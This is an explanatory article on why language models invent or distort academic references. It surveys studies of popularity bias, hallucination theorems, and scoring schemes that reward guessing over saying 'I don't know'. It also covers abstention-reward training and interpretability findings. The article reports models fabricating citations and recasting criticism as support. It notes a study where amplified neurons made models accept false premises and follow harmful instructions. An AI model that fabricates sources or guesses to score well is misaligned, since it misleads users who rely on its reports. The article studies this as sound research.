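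The gap persisted after Algaba and colleagues accounted for publication year, title length, number of authors and venue, so older papers' extra time to collect citations does not explain it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 showed the same bias. When the researchers told GPT-4 which of its references did not exist and asked for replacements, the share that existed rose to about 87%, but the new references had nearly the same characteristics as the old ones, so the bias toward famous work remained.

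In the same experiment, each of GPT-4's suggestions can be compared with what the human authors had cited at the same point. The humans' choice was typically very highly cited where GPT-4 named a work that the paper cited, and much less known where GPT-4 invented a reference. Popularity bias and fabrication therefore seem closely linked, with the model recalling famous works and making up references where a specialist would cite something obscure.

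*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) extended this to all fields of research. The researchers sampled 10,000 papers published in leading journals between 1999 and 2021. They gave GPT-4o each paper's title, authors, year, journal and abstract, and asked for as many references as the paper contained. It produced about 274,500, of which 116,939 (43%) matched a record in their database. The share stayed between 40% and 50% whatever the year of the paper. The matching rules were strict, so the true share of real references is probably somewhat higher.

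About 90% of the references that existed were among the 10% most cited works in their field and year. More than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the rate for the references the human authors chose.

Garbled references to obscure works can only partly explain, at most, why GPT-4o's real references are so highly cited. Researchers can look up citation counts only for works that exist. If GPT-4o generated references to works of every kind but garbled the obscure ones, the remaining references would look famous even without a bias toward famous works. Algaba and colleagues tested this by trimming the human lists to their most cited works. If 12 of GPT-4o's references for a paper existed, for example, they compared them with the 12 most cited works in the human list. GPT-4o's references still had more citations.

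Short titles and author lists are also easier to reproduce correctly. The existing references had shorter titles than the human ones and mostly one to three authors, compared with typically two to six. GPT-4o also drew on a limited set of works, and 28.7% of its existing references appeared for more than one of the 10,000 papers.

### Does the bias persist in newer models?

Several studies from 2026 suggest that models favor highly cited papers. In Naser's audit of ten models, the median number of citations per confirmed reference ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to over 1,100 for GPT-5-nano, while the median for the four fields was between 50 and 100. This comparison exaggerates the bias because the prompts asked for "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" works, which tend to have many citations.

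Comparing the models is fairer because they all received the same prompts. The two GPT-5 models cited works with the highest median citation counts and had the lowest hallucination rates under the stricter scoring. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 cited works with the lowest counts and had the highest rates under the more lenient scoring. The GPT-5 models also gave far fewer references than the others. Ten models are too few to establish this firmly, but a model may achieve a low fabrication rate partly by keeping to works that are hard to get wrong. Such references are more useful to a student who needs the classics than to a specialist who already knows them.

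Naser also found that 77% to 92% of each model's confirmed references were free to read online, compared with 50% to 55% of the literature in general. This fits the idea that models learned more from free literature.

Xu and colleagues repeated their requests to 13 models and looked at which titles kept coming back. In computer vision it was U-Net, a network for outlining objects in medical images, and in graphics it was NeRF, a method for building three-dimensional scenes from photographs. Almost anyone working in these fields would recognise them.

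The newest and most careful comparison with human authors is *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,746 papers on language technology from three 2025 conferences. The researchers removed one citing sentence at a time and gave a model the sentences on either side, the section heading, the paper's title, venue and year, and the number of works the missing sentence had cited. The model had to write a new sentence and name the same number of real works. All the papers came out after the six models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the reference lists.

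Depending on the model, the cited works had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those humans chose for the same kind of sentence. The ratio was highest for DeepSeek-V3.2 (4.45), followed by GPT-5.1 (3.59) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (3.58). The gap was much smaller in sentences that disagreed with the cited work or presented it as a rival, where two models chose less-cited works than humans did.

GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, both recent general-purpose models, still lean heavily toward famous work, although an older result suggested that scale might solve this problem. *Galactica* (2022) tested how well a language model for science could predict citations, and found that the distribution of works the model cited came closer to the real one as the model got larger. None of these comparisons includes the models of late 2026, which may recall obscure papers better.

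### On the right topic, but is it evidence?

The real papers that models suggest are usually related to the topic. In the GPT-4o experiment, Algaba and colleagues converted titles and abstracts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when texts are about similar things. The real references GPT-4o suggested were about as close to each paper as the human references, and much closer than references taken from other papers in the same field.

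The invented references were slightly closer still, which makes sense if the model builds titles from the words in the abstract. An invented title can match the request perfectly because, unlike a real one, it wasn't chosen for another purpose. A very close match therefore doesn't show that the source exists.

Only 8.78% of the existing references appeared in the reference list of the paper concerned, which shows that the model was not reproducing memorised reference lists. The others aren't necessarily bad choices, since a dozen works might serve equally well as background.

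Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, used the same 10,000 papers to test whether software could distinguish GPT-4o's reference lists from human ones. The software was right about 61% of the time when it had only the pattern of which works cite which, compared with 50% for guessing. It reached 93% when it also had the content of the titles and abstracts. Results were similar for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though its lists were somewhat harder to identify from the content.

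The same study also found that about 6% of GPT-4o's suggestions were published after the paper that was meant to cite them. Such a work may be on the right topic, but it could not have been a source for that paper.

Checking whether a source is on topic is a much weaker test than the one Shaik applied to the agricultural sources. Wikipedia's page on soil pH would easily pass the topic check. The large studies show that models can name relevant literature from memory, which is useful for finding things to read, but they don't show that a work supports the sentence that cites it.

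Liu and colleagues give one reason to doubt that it will. Some of the human sentences they removed had cited a work to disagree with it or improve on it. Depending on the model, 12.5% to 31.1% of the replacements for these sentences cited a work in support instead. The reverse change happened in at most 7.6% of cases. Another language model classified the sentences, and its labels agreed only moderately with those of human readers, but a second model and three human annotators found the same general shift. By replacing criticism with an approving citation of a famous work, a model can make a disagreement in the literature look like consensus.

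### Human habits and less-known work

Human authors favour famous papers too. A paper with many citations is easier to come across, so it collects more, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. People also prefer prestigious journals and short titles, and they sometimes cite to persuade rather than to inform. The human reference lists in these studies therefore record what researchers do, which is not necessarily good practice. The models show a stronger version of a bias that was already in their training data.

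Human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7% to 10% of the citations that Liu and colleagues could trace through a network of co-authors, compared with 0.5% to 1.6% for the models. The lower rate could help an author look beyond a small circle of colleagues, and it removes one way of inflating citation counts. But many researchers hear about new and little-known work through those colleagues, and the models have no substitute for them.

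The loss is greatest in sentences that disagree with earlier research, where such work matters most. Human authors tended to cite recent papers with fewer citations in these sentences, presumably because those were the rival methods they were trying to beat. The models cited works 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the humans' choices, so a reader would learn about the established method but not its current competitors.

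A model is less likely to suggest a less-known paper than a famous one, and more likely to invent a reference where a specialist would have cited the less-known paper. If authors accept the famous suggestions, those papers gain more citations and appear in more of the text that future models learn from. This feedback is plausible, but these experiments measured only what models suggest, not how many of the suggestions authors used.

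## Why does training lead a model to invent references?

Real text keeps mentioning works that are absent from a model's training data, so pre-training teaches the model to give some probability to references it hasn't encountered. The model can't distinguish the real ones from the invented ones, and most that it produces are invented. Later training could teach it to decline to give a reference, but the tests developers use to compare models usually give no credit for declining.

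### Facts that no pattern predicts

A model can learn spelling and grammar from examples because they follow patterns, but there is almost no pattern to who wrote which paper. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares the two cases to sorting photographs of pets. With enough labelled examples, software can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it can't learn to predict each pet's birthday, because nothing in the photograph determines the date.

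Kalai and Vempala (2023) turned this idea into a theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, whose truth a learner can't work out from the rest of the training data. Their examples include what a named person had for lunch last Tuesday and the details of a research article.

The theorem applies to calibrated models, whose probabilities match real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala group together all the statements that a language model is about equally likely to generate. The model is calibrated if, on average, the statements in each group are as likely to appear in natural text as the model is to generate them.

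Pre-training pushes models toward calibration because it minimises a loss that is large when the model gives a low probability to the text that comes next. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a model gives too much total probability to the statements it rates as likely, scaling all those probabilities down by the same factor would reduce the loss. Training therefore still has room to improve such a model. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this argument. The model was well calibrated after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards some answers over others.

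### The theorem

Let n be the number of training documents. The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear in exactly one document, divided by n. Kalai and Vempala proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ plausible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The proof makes three main assumptions:

- The documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change. Each contains at most one arbitrary fact, and all of these facts are true.
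- Plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. This seems safe for references, because people could combine names, titles and years in far more ways than there are publications.
- The training data gives no hint about the statements it leaves out. Each of them is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency.

The bound depends on the last assumption. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that if unseen statements can differ in expected frequency, the correction grows with the size of the training set until the bound guarantees nothing.

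Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Each question now has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. A singleton is a question that appears exactly once among the N training examples with an answer other than "I don't know". If every question has at least k wrong answers, and δ is the miscalibration, then, again with a probability of at least 99%,

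error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/k − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

### An example with ten mentions

Suppose the training data mentions papers ten times. Four of the mentions are of paper A, two of B, two of C, one of D and one of E. Two of the ten mentions are singletons, so the singleton rate is 20%. (Two of the five papers appear only once, which is 40%, but the theorem divides by mentions.)

The model may have memorised both D and E, but the singletons still matter because they indicate how many papers the data has missed. By a rule that goes back to Alan Turing, the chance that the next mention is of an unseen paper is about the share of mentions so far that are singletons, which here is 20%.

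A calibrated model therefore gives about 20% of its probability to references other than A to E. A few of these are real, but the model can't distinguish them from the enormous number of plausible combinations. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to invented references, so about one in five of the references it writes will be fabricated.

Kalai and colleagues reach the same figure by treating the model as a judge of references. It judges equal numbers of real and false references, and accepts only those to which it gives more than a certain probability. It accepts A to E and rejects everything else, including the 20% of real references it has never seen. These wrongly rejected references make up 10% of the test. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when judging, so here it is at least about 20%.

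With only ten mentions (N = 10), the term (35 + 6 ln N)/√N is about 15, so the theorem's lower bound on the error rate is far below zero and guarantees nothing. With a billion mentions, the term is about 0.005, and a singleton rate of 20% would guarantee an error rate of nearly 20% if the model is calibrated and each question has many possible wrong answers.

### Where the bound does not apply

A model that abstains whenever it lacks a fact can avoid these errors. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program isn't calibrated, because it declines far more often than the writers of its training text, who rarely began a reference and then wrote that they had forgotten the rest. The theorem therefore shows that errors are unavoidable only for models that imitate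 their training text closely, as base models do.

The bound also has little bearing on works that appear many times in training, so Kalai and Vempala don't think it explains invented references. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on university web pages and in several indexes. They conclude that there is "no inherent statistical necessity to hallucinate reference titles", except perhaps those of very recent publications. They suggest limited capacity as another possible cause, since a model's weights have to store far more than article titles.

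This concession may go too far. Developers remove many duplicates from training data, so a title that appears on ten web pages may appear fewer times in the corpus. Users also usually ask for a paper that supports a particular claim, and rarely ask whether a paper exists. The link between that claim and that paper may appear in one document or none. The singleton rate for such links, which neither theoretical paper measures, could be high even if almost every title appears repeatedly.

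Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use country capitals as the contrasting case in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the argument published in *Nature*. Models rarely get capitals wrong because every capital appears many times in the training data.

### How much repetition helps

Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, tested whether models also recall references better when the training data repeats them. GPT-4.1's training data is private, so Niimi used Google Scholar citation counts as a stand-in for repetition. Niimi asked the model for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 described a real paper with at least one wrong detail, and 17 matched no known paper.

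Niimi then compared each reference to a real paper with the correct reference and scored their similarity, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (correlation 0.75). This analysis covers 81 references, although 15 and 68 add up to 83.

A second comparison, between references above and below the median citation count, is less informative because it includes the 17 invented works, which have no citations and so automatically fall in the lower group.

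Niimi concludes that GPT-4.1 reproduces papers almost word for word once they have more than about 1,000 citations. In an extended version, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), the threshold is 1,248, the citation count of the least-cited paper in a cluster of near-perfect matches. Recall begins to replace guessing at about 90 citations, the midpoint of a fitted curve.

Niimi's data are better evidence that recall improves steadily with citation count than that it becomes reliable above the upper threshold. The fitted line gives an average similarity of only about 0.74 at 1,000 citations. One reference that scored 0.80 had the right title but invented co-authors, journal, volume and pages. The model also gave the wrong year and venue for a paper on retrieval that had more than 12,000 citations.

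Titles and first authors became more accurate even at fairly low citation counts, but co-authors and journals were rarely right below about 1,000 citations. This makes sense because a blog post about a paper will probably give its title and first author but not its journal and page numbers.

The accuracy of the year was unrelated to the number of citations. Niimi suggests that the model guesses a year when the topic was popular. A simpler explanation is that the model followed the prompt, which asked for "recent" papers and included a sample record dated 2023. All four faulty references in the extended version's table of errors are dated 2023.

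Repetition can also cause errors when several famous works resemble each other. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, and other researchers have written surveys with similar titles. GPT-4.1 generated a reference that listed Goodfellow's co-authors but gave the title as "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which matches neither paper.

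### Marking that rewards a guess

Even if pre-training makes a model likely to invent references, later training could teach it to say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of marking tests discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining to answer.

Suppose a model is 30% sure of a reference. If a correct reference earns one point and a wrong one earns none, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Guessing therefore scores better on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

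If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the same guess earns 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, so the model should abstain. In general, if a wrong answer costs L points, guessing pays only when the model's chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). For a cost of 3, that is 75%. (The 2025 paper lists a cost of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as does the version in *Nature*.)

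OpenAI compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The table shows their results per 100 questions and their scores under three marking schemes.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs nothing | 22 | 24 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | −4 | −51 |
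| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | −56 | −201 |

Counting only right answers ranks o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the other model. Penalizing wrong answers reverses the order, but a model that refused every question would then score zero and beat both.

Marking affects a model's behaviour in two ways. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by their test scores. Many also apply the same marking during training, through reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine mark answers as either right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains an invention.

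The *Nature* version shows why a developer might reject a method that reduces errors. Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if they judged their own two answers inconsistent. All four models made fewer errors, but their accuracy scores fell because they also gave fewer right answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the marking rule in each question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty for errors and abstain when the penalty is high.

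### A request for ten references

The wording of a request can have a similar effect. When a prompt asks for ten references and the model has written six and the number 7, the most likely continuation is another reference, because people who write reference lists don't usually stop halfway to say they can't remember the next one.

The scoring adds to this pressure when it rewards real references but doesn't penalize invented ones. Suppose a model can list six references that each have a 90% chance of being real and four more that each have a 20% chance. If each real reference earns one point, listing only the first six earns 5.4 points on average, and listing all ten earns 6.2. If each invented reference also loses 3 points, the averages become 3.6 for the six and −5.2 for all ten.

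Niimi's prompt, like GhostCite's, required a fixed number of references with no explanation. The model could leave an uncertain field blank, but Niimi acknowledges that the format effectively ruled out "I don't know". The prompt may therefore have caused some of the 17 invented papers.

But a model sometimes leaves part of a requested format blank. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* also asked the model, again in a strict format, which later works had cited each of the 50 publications. The model gave no answer for 36 publications. For the other 14, it listed 53 works, none of which matched any of the 638 real citing works.

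Later training probably strengthens the effect of a request by teaching models to give users what they ask for, even when the model can't recall it. That would help explain the difference Naboulsi found between base models and models with further training.

### Objections to the theory

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) disputes the claim that models hallucinate because tests reward guessing. It argues that a model is only guessing if it could have withheld an answer. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, can't do this because they always have to produce a next token. On this view, incentives can change the style of the output but can't remove the need to generate something.

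OpenAI replies in its summary that language models can abstain when they are uncertain. "I don't know" is itself a string of tokens, and training can make it more or less probable. The SimpleQA results support this reply, since one model abstained on 52% of the questions and the other on only 1%. They are different models, so marking may not account for the whole gap, but the gap is too large to be only a difference in style. The objection is stronger as a claim about what goes on inside a model, because the ability to write "I don't know" doesn't show that a model can detect when it lacks a fact.

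Kalai and colleagues argue that models will still need to abstain sometimes, despite the objection that better models with search will eventually answer everything correctly. Some questions, they reply, have no answer that anyone could find, and right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess when a search fails. This applies especially to references, because a user may ask for a study that proves a false claim. There may be no suitable paper to find, and the best response is then to say so.

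### Training that rewards abstention

The obvious remedy is to reward the model during training for declining to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) credits Godin and colleagues with proposing this for question answering in 2019. Recent tests show that it can work, but also that a simple penalty for errors can go wrong.

*KARL* (2026) compared two kinds of reward on Llama 3.1 8B. With a plain right-or-wrong reward, the model became more accurate but stopped abstaining altogether, as expected from Kalai and colleagues' argument. The other reward gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. With that reward, the model began to abstain too much early in training and didn't recover.

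This happens because the model writes several answers to each question, and the algorithm makes the answers that scored above the group's average more probable. Suppose that, of eight answers, five are wrong and score −1, while three are abstentions and score 0. The average is −0.625, so the algorithm makes the abstentions more probable, even if the model could have learned the right answer with more practice. Once all eight are abstentions, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing more from them.

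*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives failures of this kind mathematically and calls the results a "dynamical caveat" to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. Even if a marking scheme makes honest abstention the best strategy, training may not lead the model to it. The paper's fix resembles a method by Damani and colleagues, in which the model always answers but also states its confidence. The reward combines correctness with a Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. A wrong answer loses 0.81 points on this score if the model stated 90% confidence, but only 0.09 if it stated 30%.

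Other researchers adjust the reward for abstaining. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search, sets this reward for each question based on an estimate of how often the model answers it correctly. If the model is right 30% of the time, refusing earns a base reward of 0.7, while answering earns 0.3 on average. If it is right 80% of the time, refusing earns only 0.2. An extra penalty applies when the model refuses too many questions in a batch, to stop it from refusing everything.

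Fixed rewards sometimes work. *TIAR* (2026) reports that Wei and colleagues reduced hallucination by 19.1% in 2025 with a three-way reward, the same general approach that collapsed in KARL's experiment. The result may depend on how often the model is right at the start, because when a group of answers includes a right one, the algorithm can reinforce that answer instead of abstention.

References would be harder to grade than the single-answer questions in these experiments because many papers may suit the same request. Developers would also have to decide how heavily to penalize a corrupted reference or an unsupported citation compared with an invented reference.

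## What happens inside the model when it names a paper it does not know?

In the one case researchers have traced closely, a language model named the wrong paper, apparently because it recognised the researcher's name. That recognition weakened the internal signals that normally make the model decline to answer, and the model gave a plausible title instead. Researchers have also found that some internal activity differs between right and wrong details in a reference, but the evidence that particular neurons cause the errors is weak.

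### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Models like it process text in a stack of layers, each containing thousands of simple units called neurons. These become more or less active depending on the text so far, and their activity shapes the prediction of the next token.

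Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the neurons with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word, a topic or a person. They traced which features activated or suppressed which others as the model produced an answer. Then they strengthened or weakened some features in the real model to see whether its answers changed as expected.

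They began with an unknown name, Michael Batkin. When the model only had to continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball", the kind of guess that pre-training encourages. When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and said that it couldn't find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues explain the difference in four steps:

1. The format of a conversation between a user and an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features. They are therefore on by default, whatever the question.
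2. An unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. A familiar name activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the other two groups.
4. If the "can't answer" features stay active, the model starts to apologise. If they don't, features for the topic of the question lead it to an answer.

In an example of the third step, a user asked which sport Michael Jordan played. The model's "can't answer" features were weak or inactive, and it replied "Basketball".

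Interventions mostly supported this account. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, and sometimes said chess. When they weakened the same features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

But strengthening the "unknown name" features didn't make the model decline to answer about Jordan, though the account suggests it should have. The researchers also had to change features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects. They conclude that their findings capture "only a part of the story". Their examples are also selected successes, since the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

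### A familiar author and the wrong paper

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the model said it couldn't confidently name one.

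For Batson, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features were active and the "known answer" features were not. Strengthening the "known answer" features made the model invent an answer. For Karpathy, several of the features that had responded to Michael Jordan were active, though more weakly. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer.

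Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes such errors as a "misfire" that can occur when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. That doesn't quite fit the Karpathy example. The model answered with a deep learning paper, so it had probably learned what he works on, but it lacked a reliable link between him and a particular paper.

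The experiments explain much less about how the model chose the title than about why it answered at all. Lindsey and colleagues suggest it made a reasonable guess from Karpathy's field. The paper is real, so this is a corrupted reference. Nobody has traced in the same way how a model composes a title that doesn't exist.

Most people who want evidence ask about a topic without naming an author. Lindsey and colleagues think that familiar topics can also suppress the "can't answer" features. If so, a question about soil or heart disease would usually switch off the default refusal even if the model can't recall a suitable paper, though they didn't test this.

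### Familiar is not the same as real

Other models have similar signals. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two versions of Google's Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for directions (patterns of activity across many neurons) that appeared almost only with known names or almost only with unknown ones.

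Ferrando and colleagues found both kinds of direction, and the same directions worked for all four types of name. In the smaller model, one direction responded to the film title "12 Angry Men" and another to the altered title "20 Angry Men". They replicated the main findings in Llama 3.1 8B.

To test whether these directions affect behaviour, the researchers asked the smaller Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the model decline to answer almost every time. Altering its weights so that it could no longer produce that direction made it decline much less often. Strengthening the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

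The "unknown" direction also seems to interfere with recall. Some parts of the model, called attention heads, copy facts about a name to the place where the answer begins. Strengthening the "unknown" direction reduced these heads' attention to the name, even when the model had learned facts about it.

Ferrando and colleagues found the directions in base models, but the same directions controlled refusals in the chat versions. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have used a signal that pre-training had already produced.

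A user can't rely on this signal to tell whether a reference is real. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a family of Polish language models, found that a measure of familiarity gave similar scores to invented athletes and to real but obscure ones. Refusals can follow the same pattern. Gemma-4-12B, which the study included for comparison, was asked each question five times and declined every time for 24 of 42 invented athletes, 28 of 42 obscure real ones and 7 of 42 well-known ones. If references work the same way, a model that declines whenever a title seems unfamiliar would avoid many invented references, but would also leave out the little-known papers that specialists need.

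The opposite mistake is possible too. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes false answers with no basis in what the model has learned from those that come from strong but misleading associations. The second kind looked much like correct recall inside the model. The Karpathy answer seems to be of this kind, since both he and the paper are closely associated with deep learning.

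### Errors in each part of a reference

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) studied the references models write when they do answer. They asked nine open-weight models for lists of 5, 10 and 15 references on 50 computer science topics, in eight citation styles. This produced about 108,000 references, or 12,000 per model. Software compared each reference with the OpenAlex database, and a language model with web search checked the doubtful cases. Two experts reviewed a sample of 200 labels and agreed with 93% of them.

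Authors were the least accurate field for every model and list length. No model got more than 20.4% of author lists right, and with 15 references per request the best managed 13.3%. Qwen2.5-32B, which most often got a whole reference right, had these results:

| | 5 references requested | 15 references requested |
|---|---|---|
| Authors right | 16.0% | 13.1% |
| Venue right | 39.8% | 38.6% |
| Year right | 43.0% | 40.6% |
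| Title right | 45.8% | 40.2% |
| DOI right | 54.9% | 53.5% |
| Whole reference right | 10.5% | 8.0% |

The DOI figures are surprising, since identifiers are usually among the hardest details to recall. Chen and colleagues suggest that this model memorised an unusually large number of them. But their software looked up a reference by its DOI first, so a DOI that led to the wrong paper may sometimes have counted as correct. That would also explain how a model could get more DOIs right than titles.

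The error rate was clearly lower for the first two references in a list, jumped at the third, and then stayed roughly level. Chen and colleagues think that models begin with the works they recall most reliably and soon run out of them. This fits the models' tendency to cite famous works, since a topic has only a few of those. The pattern may also explain why Xu and colleagues saw no consistent effect of list length, because most entries in even their shortest lists come after the second.

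Citation style made almost no difference, but models with extra training on step-by-step reasoning often recalled references less well. In lists of 15, 2.9% of the references from Qwen2.5-14B were fully correct, compared with 0.4% from a version trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

### Reading the errors from the model's activity

Chen and colleagues next tested whether Qwen2.5-32B's internal activity differs between correct and incorrect details. They fed the model's references back into it, with tags marking where each field began and ended, and recorded the activity at every token. For each field, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from this activity whether the field is wrong, and tested it on topics not in its training data.

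They report the results as AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. The AUC equals the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random token from a wrong field than to a random token from a correct field. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

The probes scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the citation field they were trained on, but between 0.46 and 0.59 on a different field, which is close to guessing. A probe that detects wrong authors is therefore almost useless for detecting wrong years.

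Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents errors in each field separately. This is possible, but names and digits produce very different activity whether or not they are correct, so a simple probe trained on one could fail on the other even if both errors had the same cause. The separation was also weaker when they repeated the test on Mistral Small, where probes transferred better between fields.

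The probes read the model's activity at the tokens of the finished field, so they also do not show that the model had a signal of the error before writing it. They may partly pick up what the field contains. The year probe worked best at the second of 64 layers, where little processing has taken place, so it may simply have learned that recent years are more often wrong.

### Looking for the neurons responsible

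A probe can show that a model contains information about errors without showing which neurons carry it. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, tried to find those neurons in six open-weight models. They asked each model every trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They then trained a classifier to recognise the wrong answers, with a penalty that pushes the weight of most neurons to zero. The neurons left with positive weights were more active in wrong answers, and the researchers called them hallucination neurons, or H-neurons.

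Fewer than 0.1% of neurons qualified. Using these alone, the classifier correctly labeled 70% to 84% of new trivia answers as right or wrong, compared with 56% to 68% using the same number of randomly chosen neurons. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine with a made-up name, it was 96.7% accurate for Llama 3.3 70B but 43.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. The neurons also predicted errors in the base versions of the models, so they probably arise in pre-training.

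When Gao and colleagues made the neurons more active, the models generally became more compliant. They more often accepted false premises, gave up correct answers when a user objected, and followed harmful instructions. An invented answer may therefore be one result of a general tendency to give users what they ask for. But the experiment measured compliance, not whether switching the neurons off makes answers more accurate, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that simply making the neurons more or less active is not enough to control hallucination.

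Chen and colleagues adapted this method to references. For each neuron n in a layer, they calculated

contribution of n = |activation of n| × length of n's output weights ÷ length of the layer's whole output

and averaged it over the tokens of a field. This measures how large the neuron's effect is compared with the layer's total output. Qwen2.5-32B has 1,769,472 such neurons.

They then trained a classifier for each field with two penalties. One sets most weights to zero, and the other spreads weight across neurons that are active together, so that the choice between them is less arbitrary. They repeated the training on 20 random half-samples and kept the neurons that were selected more than 60% of the time and whose higher activity went with more errors. This left 224 neurons for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs. When they shuffled the labels as a check,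 no neuron met both criteria.

### Do these neurons cause the errors?

To find out, Chen and colleagues multiplied the activity of the selected neurons by a fixed number while the model wrote new references. Multiplying by 4 amplifies the neurons, and multiplying by 0 switches them off. They also switched off equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons. In each condition, the model wrote about 100 references, five per request, across ten topics and two citation styles. The table shows how accurate each field was when they changed the neurons selected for it.

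| Field | No change | Selected neurons × 4 | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 4.7% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 8.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 27.7% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 31.6% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 38.1% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Quadrupling the activity of these 224 neurons cut title accuracy from 76.3% to 4.7%, a fall too large to be chance. It also cut author accuracy to 0.0% and DOI accuracy to 2.4%. Doubling the activity lowered title accuracy by only about three points. These results show that strong interference with the neurons makes references inaccurate, but not that the neurons produce errors in normal use. Chen and colleagues report no test in which they amplified random neurons, so we can't tell how much of the damage any equally strong disturbance would have done.

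Switching the neurons off is the better test of whether they normally cause errors, and it had a small effect. Title accuracy rose by 6.5 points and author accuracy by 6.2, DOI accuracy hardly changed, and year and venue accuracy fell. With 100 independent references per condition, the margin of error on a difference like the one for titles would be about 11 points either way. The abstract's claim that suppression "improves performance across fields" is therefore too strong.

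These figures may be noisy. Amplifying the DOI neurons should have made references worse, but it raised author accuracy to 23.7%, the same level reached by switching off the author neurons.

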